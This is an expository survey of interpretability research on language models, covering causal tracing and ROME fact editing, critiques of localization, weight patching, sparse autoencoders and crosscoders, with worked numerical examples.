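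Chughtai and colleagues measured this with direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component's output adds directly to the score of any word. This works because the residual stream is a sum and the final step from it to the word scores is nearly linear. A head's output is also a weighted sum over positions, so they split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the first part was on average more than ten times the second, a relation head if the reverse held, and a mixed head otherwise.

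Subject heads extract properties of a fixed kind, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. One head that extracts sports gave "basketball" a significant boost on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads boost many possible answers, such as a wide range of capitals, without boosting the correct one more than the others. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads hardly depend on the subject. Mixed heads do some of both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt mostly behave like relation heads and boost a whole category of answers.

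The paper illustrates this kind of addition with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if a number is even, another adds 1 if the number is divisible by 3, and a fixed threshold of 1.5 separates "yes" from "no". The numbers 4 and 9 each score 1 and fail, while 12 scores 2 and passes. Neither circuit can identify multiples of 6 on its own. In the same way, a component may contribute to factual recall without containing the fact.

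A causal trace adds noise to the subject, so it misses relation heads that ignore the subject, even though the model may need them to answer with a country at all. Chughtai and colleagues raise a similar objection to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, because the logit difference between two names shows how the model chooses between them but not how it determines that the answer should be a name.

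Their own evidence also has limits. They wrote the small set of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. Direct attribution also misses any effect a component has through later layers. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Rewriting one association

If middle MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one such layer. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W₂, as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations, and the value is the layer's output, W₂k. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention.)

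To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds in three steps.

1. It finds a key for the subject. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the neuron activations at the last token, and averages them. Call the average k\*.
2. It finds a value for the new fact. Without changing any weights, it searches for an output vector v\* that, when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token, makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
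3. It changes W₂ so that k\* now yields v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W₂(new) = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W₂k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes which directions ordinary keys use. The change is rank-one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) times the change made for k\*.

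Suppose there are only two neurons, that k\* = (1, 1), and that C is 9 for the first neuron, 1 for the second, and zero elsewhere. A key (1, 0), which uses only the more active first neuron, receives 0.1 of the change, while a key (0, 1) receives 0.9. Without C, each would receive half. The formula thus puts most of the edit on the less active neuron, where it is less likely to affect ordinary text.

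### Results against fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues used two datasets to compare ROME with two forms of fine-tuning that train one layer on the new statement. The constrained form also limits how much any weight can change.

The first, zsRE, is a standard set of questions and answers. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new answer for 99.8 percent of 10,000 records, compared with 99.6 percent after fine-tuning and 92.3 percent after constrained fine-tuning. ROME also did well on rephrased questions, though not as well as two editors trained specifically on zsRE. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed with any method (24.2 percent both before editing and with ROME, and 23.2 percent with fine-tuning). But this last test is weak, because the unrelated facts come from a huge range, and an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

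They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. An edit succeeds if it makes the false answer more probable than the true one, both in the original wording and in rephrasings. For similar subjects that share the true answer, the true answer should remain more probable. The table shows the percentage of successes on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

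| Model and editor | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

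Ordinary fine-tuning also applies the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one, and constrained fine-tuning often fails when the wording changes. ROME largely avoids both problems. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still gave physics as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

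Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated by models after 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text as that of constrained fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. Each edit works in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

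Meng and colleagues applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token to compare editing with causal tracing. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and generalised best to new wordings at layer 18. They took the match with the causal traces as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

That match is between averages. If the layer with the strongest trace is where the model stores a fact, then a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to edit there than one that traces to layer 3. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

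Many of the facts did not trace to the layers that editors usually change. Model editors typically work on layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but the effects for many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

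At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These numbers may be weak evidence on their own, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Nearly every edit worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7 percent of variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes largely from the one layer where editing fails. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored rephrasings and similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or zsRE, and located facts by setting representations to zero instead of restoring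 them.

They also tried four other editing tasks, in case replacing a fact was the wrong comparison: erasing the fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it produces when the subject is noisy, and making it give the right answer despite the noise. They made the edits with ROME, with a related method that spreads the edit over several layers, and by fine-tuning one or five layers. On these tasks, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving much more to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 points. The largest gain came from forcing the right answer onto a noisy subject, the task most similar to causal tracing itself. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing each fact.

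### How an edit can work where the fact is not

Both sets of results can be true because an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose five MLP layers each raise the score of "Seattle" by 1, and an edit to another layer raises the score of "Paris" by 12. The model now answers "Paris", although the weights of those five layers are unchanged. ROME favours this outcome because it chooses v\* to make the new answer probable given the contributions of all the other layers.

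Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable. If so, edits should succeed at many layers, and a successful edit at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. The two papers disagree about how plausible interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that reordering layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage performance.

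Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way in which an edit can mislead. It concerns patching along a single direction v of an MLP layer's neuron activations. If a and b are the activations on two prompts, the patched activation is

b + (v · a − v · b)v

with v of length 1. Suppose the layer has two neurons. The first differs between the prompts, but W₂ ignores it. The second could change the answer, but is zero on both prompts. The activations are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Replacing b with a as a whole has no effect, since only the ignored neuron changes.

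We now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The readings are 1/√2 for a and −1/√2 for b, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1). The second neuron is now active and the answer changes, although the layer used neither neuron to tell the prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. They found it in GPT-2's indirect-object task and in factual recall, and showed that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit like ROME's can therefore succeed through such a pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

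Hase and colleagues still accept that causal tracing shows where a model's representations carry factual information. In their view, editing shows where an intervention can best change the model's output. They credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and point out that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. The editing results do not support inferring from a strong trace in one layer that its weights contain the fact. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, there is good evidence that MLP layers in roughly the first half of the network contribute to recall at the subject's last token, but the evidence for assigning an individual fact to an individual layer is poor.

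### Later models

The layer where a causal trace peaks may change with the wording of a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger*, a 2026 paper on a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that the peak for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when "is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, and the highest point of a broad peak can shift without much change in the peak's shape. Still, *KnowledgeDebugger* reasonably concludes that causal tracing may be unsuitable for finding a single layer.

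The standard editing recipe, as *EngramEdit* (2026) describes it, is still to locate a fact, compute the output that the layer should produce, and change the weights to match. According to the paper, tracing either identifies the layer to edit or justifies a fixed choice of layer. A fixed choice needs only the average pattern to hold, so it is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found.

Whether the average pattern holds depends partly on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues traced facts in 17 decoders from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), using 100 correctly completed statements for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large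 effect, in some cases larger than that of restoring the MLP outputs. A DeepSeek model built on Llama showed the same pattern as Llama.

They then repeated the severing control. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when they severed the layer where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed (%) | MLP severed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
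| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention reduced this count substantially in Qwen and DeepSeek. Choe and colleagues conclude that these two models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

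Another explanation fits the same numbers. Information about "Space" can reach the position of "Needle" only through attention, so early attention may put the name together and the MLP layers may then retrieve facts about it. In that case, restoring attention would help, blocking it would hurt, and severing it after the name is complete would do little, which is what Choe and colleagues found. Their tests do not separate assembling a name from recalling a fact, and they say the cause of the difference between model families is unclear. The pattern also has exceptions within families, since blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B too.

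*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that produce text by filling in masked words. Each position in these models can attend to words on both sides, so a fact might be assembled somewhere other than at the subject's last token. The paper compares two decoders, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two diffusion models of the same size, one of which started from Qwen2.5's weights. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and editing worked best in the same region. The average pattern therefore also appears in newer models, including one from the Qwen family. As in the original study, though, agreement between averages does not show that tracing a particular fact identifies the weights that hold it.

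### Replacing weights instead of activations

These traces all intervene on activations, which combine what a component's own weights contribute with what earlier components have passed to it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the weights instead. It takes a base model and a further-trained version with the same architecture, then copies the weights of one attention head or one neuron from the further-trained model into the base model, keeping the input the same. If the base model then behaves more like the further-trained one, the copied weights contain some of what the additional training added.

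They tested this on following instructions, not on facts. The instructions came from a benchmark of requirements that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters or using no commas. Since such behaviour extends over a whole response, Sun and colleagues did not score single words. They computed a direction instead, the average difference between the trained model's residual stream with and without the instruction. They then measured how similar a model's state was to this direction. The effect of a component c is

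effect(c) = (S(base with c's new weights) − S(base)) / (S(trained) − S(base))

where S is the similarity. For comparison, they also patched activations, copying each component's activation from the trained model's run into the base model's run on the same input.

For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. In further tests, removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons also reduced performance, and restoring them recovered much more. The heads seem to collect and route a signal that comes partly from the neurons. A head can therefore rank high in activation patching even if training did not write the behaviour into its weights. Causal traces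 of facts likewise leave open whether a component stores a fact or only passes it on.

To check the connection, Sun and colleagues traced the top 20 heads back to the neurons that feed into them. On average, about 35 percent of these neurons were also among those found directly by weight patching, and the overlap reached 54 to 57 percent for the best head on each task. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because both rankings multiply the same weight differences by gradients. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching because patching every neuron exactly in a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on their hardware, compared with 28 seconds for the estimate. But in that model the estimate found only 49 percent of the 1,000 most important neurons.

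Weight patching is a better test of storage than ROME in one respect, because training rather than the researcher determined the new weights. Like ROME, though, it shows that certain weights are enough to change the model's behaviour, without ruling out that other weights could do the same. It also locates only the difference between two models. Applying it to the Space Needle would require a model that does not know the landmark's city and a copy that has learned it. The result would show where that later training stored the fact, which may not be where GPT-2 XL's original training stored it. Whole heads and layers may also be too coarse a unit for a single fact. Neuron-level traces of facts from November 2026 belong with the comparison of neurons and learned features.

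## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that the activation at "Needle" matters, but not what else it contains. A sparse autoencoder separates that activation into features without a predefined list of concepts.

### From an activation to a list of features

The method has four steps.

1. Choose one site in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation x at every token.
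2. Encode each activation as a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b). The list is usually much longer than x.
3. Rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector.
4. Adjust W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The language model stays unchanged. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce it without changing x̂, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

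The three directions 120 degrees apart from the discussion of superposition give a small example: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). They serve as both the rows of W and the feature directions, and b and c are zero. The activation (2, 0) has dot products of 2, −1 and −1 with the three rows. The ReLU turns these into strengths of 2, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is 2A, which equals the activation exactly.

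Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild it just as well, because A, B and C add up to zero. Both solutions have the same squared error, but with λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.4 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

The penalty also introduces a bias called shrinkage. If the strength of A falls from 2 to 1.9, the squared error rises by 0.01 and the penalty falls by 0.02, so training leaves the strength slightly too low.

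The encoder can also miss a good solution. In the earlier example, it gives A and B only 0.5 each when both are present at strength 1, although A + B would rebuild the activation exactly. A slower search could find the right strengths, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided one in *Towards Monosemanticity* because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read. The encoder uses a single matrix and a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

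### Controlling how many features are active

The penalty on feature strengths, called an L1 penalty, was the standard choice in early work. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two later variants that separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature during training, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

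The table applies each rule to the same five values of Wx + b.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token, whereas TopK allows the same number for a comma as for a word full of meaning. JumpReLU's loss replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features, so it no longer penalises features for being strongly active. The number of active features changes in jumps, so its gradient with respect to a threshold is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use an approximate gradient. McDougall and colleagues also set a target for the number of active features and penalise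 the squared distance from it.

### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction but does not label what it represents. To label a feature, researchers collect texts in which it is active and look for what those texts have in common. They should include weak activations as well as strong ones, because a polysemantic neuron can appear to have a single meaning if they look only at its strongest examples. For dictionaries with thousands or millions of features, a language model reads the examples and writes the descriptions.

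To test the description, Bricken and colleagues gave it to Claude without any examples and asked it to predict how active the feature would be on 540 new tokens. They scored the description by the rank correlation between the predicted and real values. McDougall and colleagues instead mixed texts that activate the feature with texts that do not, and asked a model to sort them.

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders for the Qwen language models, describes comparing each feature's average strength on texts that have a property with its average strength on texts that lack it. The features with the largest differences become the candidates.

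These procedures mostly test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. A feature labeled "Seattle" may therefore be inactive on many texts about Seattle.

### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One member of the team scored how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which was which, using examples from across the range of activation. The median score for features was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant the rater could not even form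 a hypothesis.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches this feature. Its direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so a feature might reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Measuring the feature's effect on the output gives separate evidence of whether the model uses it. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Replacing all MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions kept 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to prediction, as measured by the loss. However, such effects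 are unusually easy to establish in a one-layer model, because features act on the output almost directly.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose this location because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, which reduces the compute needed for training, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts.

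To plan the largest run, Templeton and colleagues measured how the loss depends on compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With the best combination of the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same factor. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. A low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but the team calls it only a proxy, since nobody has an independent measure of how good a dictionary is.

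In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the largest dictionary. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to about a third of it is missing from any list of active features. Recent autoencoders can do better. For its main experiments on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent. Figures for different models and numbers of active features are not directly comparable, however.

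In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working features, roughly 12 million. These dead features seem to have been a training problem rather than a limit of the method. *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of them in almost all of its dictionaries, which are much smaller and use an additional loss term to prevent dead features.

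Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons in earlier layers. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in a preceding layer. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then wrote descriptions for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activity on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. They also scored higher when Claude rated how well each description matched the text where the feature or neuron activated.

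This comparison shows that the method finds directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. It does not test whether the directions are meaningful because of what the model has learned, which requires comparison with random baselines.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 examples matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations all matched closely, but the weak ones often did not. Weak activations might reflect a related idea, low confidence, interference between overlapping directions, or a flaw in the dictionary.

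Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activation in every case, so it does not depend on the English name. It is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. That is good evidence that the model represents words and pictures of the bridge along a common direction by its middle layer.

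The word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" shows what the method returns for a single activation. The five strongest features were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

So the activation contains the landmark, the word and the broader category at the same time.

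To test what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues steered the model. At every token they kept the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and changed one feature in the rest to a fixed value v. This amounts to

x(new) = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

for a direction of length 1. With v at ten times the highest value they had observed for the feature, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

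Values this far outside the normal range were usually needed to get interesting results. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The experiment shows that pushing the model along this direction is enough to bring the bridge into the output. It is weaker evidence about the feature's role at ordinary strengths, because a large push can activate pathways the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues found with patching.

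*Qwen-Scope* uses a simpler form of steering, h(new) = h + αd, which adds a fixed amount instead of setting a fixed value. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. A feature for Chinese text was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese while leaving the English answer intact. Suppressing a feature that is already active tests its normal role better than raising it tenfold, though this is only one selected example.

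### Errors in code

Templeton and colleagues concluded that one feature from their smallest dictionary represents a broad range of errors in code, probably alongside other features for particular kinds. It first appeared to detect misspelled variables, because it was active when a Python function took an argument called "right" and then referred to "rihgt". They tested this by changing one thing at a time. The feature responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, and it was not a general detector of typing errors because it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid arguments, and its examples in ordinary text included array overflows and programs that exit with an error code.

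This evidence shows only what activates the feature. To test how the feature affects Claude's output, the researchers gave the model correct code that adds two numbers and set the feature to three times its maximum activation. Claude predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, it predicted the result that the code would have given without the fault. When they also added the symbol that marks where to enter a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function correctly, though this last result was sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

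The effects in both directions are stronger evidence than the bridge example. An arbitrary direction that just disturbed the model might well make it predict errors, but it is hard to see how it would make the model ignore a real error.

One can also steer a model without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting average activations on texts without a concept from those on texts with it. Templeton and colleagues tried this with one or two examples per concept in seven cases, which they had selected because steering with a feature worked. The simpler method worked in two. The selection favored features, however, and they expect that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

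### Active features and features that matter

How strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how the score of "Sacramento" changed relative to that of "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the steps of the inference, but the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

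Across this prompt and one about a character's mood, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12. Attribution patching with zero as the replacement value estimated that effect much better, with a correlation of about 0.81.

As a control, Templeton and colleagues asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer starts with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not, so the effects depend on the question, not just the subject. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly reflected the words of the input or the coming output, and no intermediate steps were visible.

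### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. To see why some concepts are missing, they looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. For each concept, they took the five most active features on a short prompt, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

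Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name occurs in text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having a feature when its name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had 12 million working features, so its threshold was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features.

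A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a small dictionary can represent a rare concept as a combination of common ones. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, so the level of detail in a list of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

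It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in the autoencoders' training text or in Claude's. The texts are very similar, so the two frequencies are hard to separate.

Templeton and colleagues do not believe they found anywhere near all the features, even in the middle layer, and think they may be short by orders of magnitude. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

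### One layer, chosen beforehand

A sparse autoencoder finds features only in the activations it is trained on. Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the middle layer because they trained their autoencoders only there. Their study is evidence that the concept is present in that layer, along a certain direction, and that changing it there affects the output. It does not show that the middle layer computes the concept, that the concept is strongest there, or that it is absent from the layers before and after.

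The residual stream makes this limit more serious, because a feature found at layer 20 may have been written at layer 5 and stayed there since. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that several layers each contribute a part. An autoencoder on the residual stream can capture the sum of the parts written so far, but not those that later layers add.

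### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as follows, with x(l) for the activation at layer l:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W(l)x(l) + b)

x̂(l) = D(l)f + c(l)

All layers contribute to one shared list of feature strengths, which is used to reconstruct every layer. Each feature therefore has a separate direction in each layer, given by a column of D(l). The column's length indicates how much the feature contributes to reconstructing that layer.

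Suppose two concepts are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would represent these concepts with 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and someone would have to work out which features represent the same concept. An ideal crosscoder would need only three features, one for each concept.

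Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which implies that the layers share a good deal of structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss.

In a random sample of 50 features, most peaked in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers on either side, and many were substantial across most of the model. Their directions changed considerably from layer to layer, though less than chance would predict. The direction that represents a concept in layer 10 may therefore be the wrong one to look for in layer 15, even if the concept is still there. A feature may strengthen gradually because several layers build it jointly, or because one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

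Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a problem with using these lengths to locate features. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. To measure how widely a feature is spread, they divided the sum of its values across the layers by the largest value. The score is 1 if only one layer has a nonzero value and 8 if all layers have equal values. The average feature scored above 7 when they used the lengths of its directions as the values. They then set the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time to zero and measured how much the feature's activation changed. The average score was about 2 when they used these changes instead.

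The two scores don't necessarily conflict. If a concept stays in the residual stream for eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it in one of them and still help rebuild all eight. The lengths therefore show where a feature helps rebuild activations, not which layers the crosscoder uses to detect it. Neither score shows which layer of the language model produced the concept.

Demou and colleagues propose a version in which features share a limited set of patterns across layers. Training also hides randomly chosen layers from the encoder, so a feature that relies on a single layer often fails. This version reduced the reconstruction error by 25 to 50 percent and roughly doubled the dependence score. A language model also rated 3 to 13 times as many features as coherent in meaning. The lower error is a real improvement, but the wider spread across layers is less informative about the model because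 the random hiding directly rewards features that draw on several layers.

Crosscoders can compare snapshots of one model during training as well as layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them this way to follow when features emerge.

### Suites that cover every layer

The other way to avoid choosing one layer is to train a separate autoencoder on each. Few researchers have the compute for this, so several groups have published suites of trained autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor in December that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

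McDougall and colleagues trained their autoencoders at three places in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. This can help locate a feature's origin more precisely than an autoencoder on the residual stream alone. If a feature for Seattle first appears in the output of an MLP layer, that layer may have produced it. An attention feature is harder to trace to a particular head because a single autoencoder covers all the heads in a layer.

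The suite also contains crosscoders, but each covers only four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth. They are restricted so that each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This prevents later layers from influencing the description of earlier ones and gives each feature a definite starting layer, though only from among those four.

*Qwen-Scope* provides autoencoders for the residual stream in every layer of seven models, with 50 or 100 active features per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds autoencoders for Qwen3 models at three positions in each layer. These autoencoder suites have kept growing, although Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team now gives lower priority to fundamental research on such tools.

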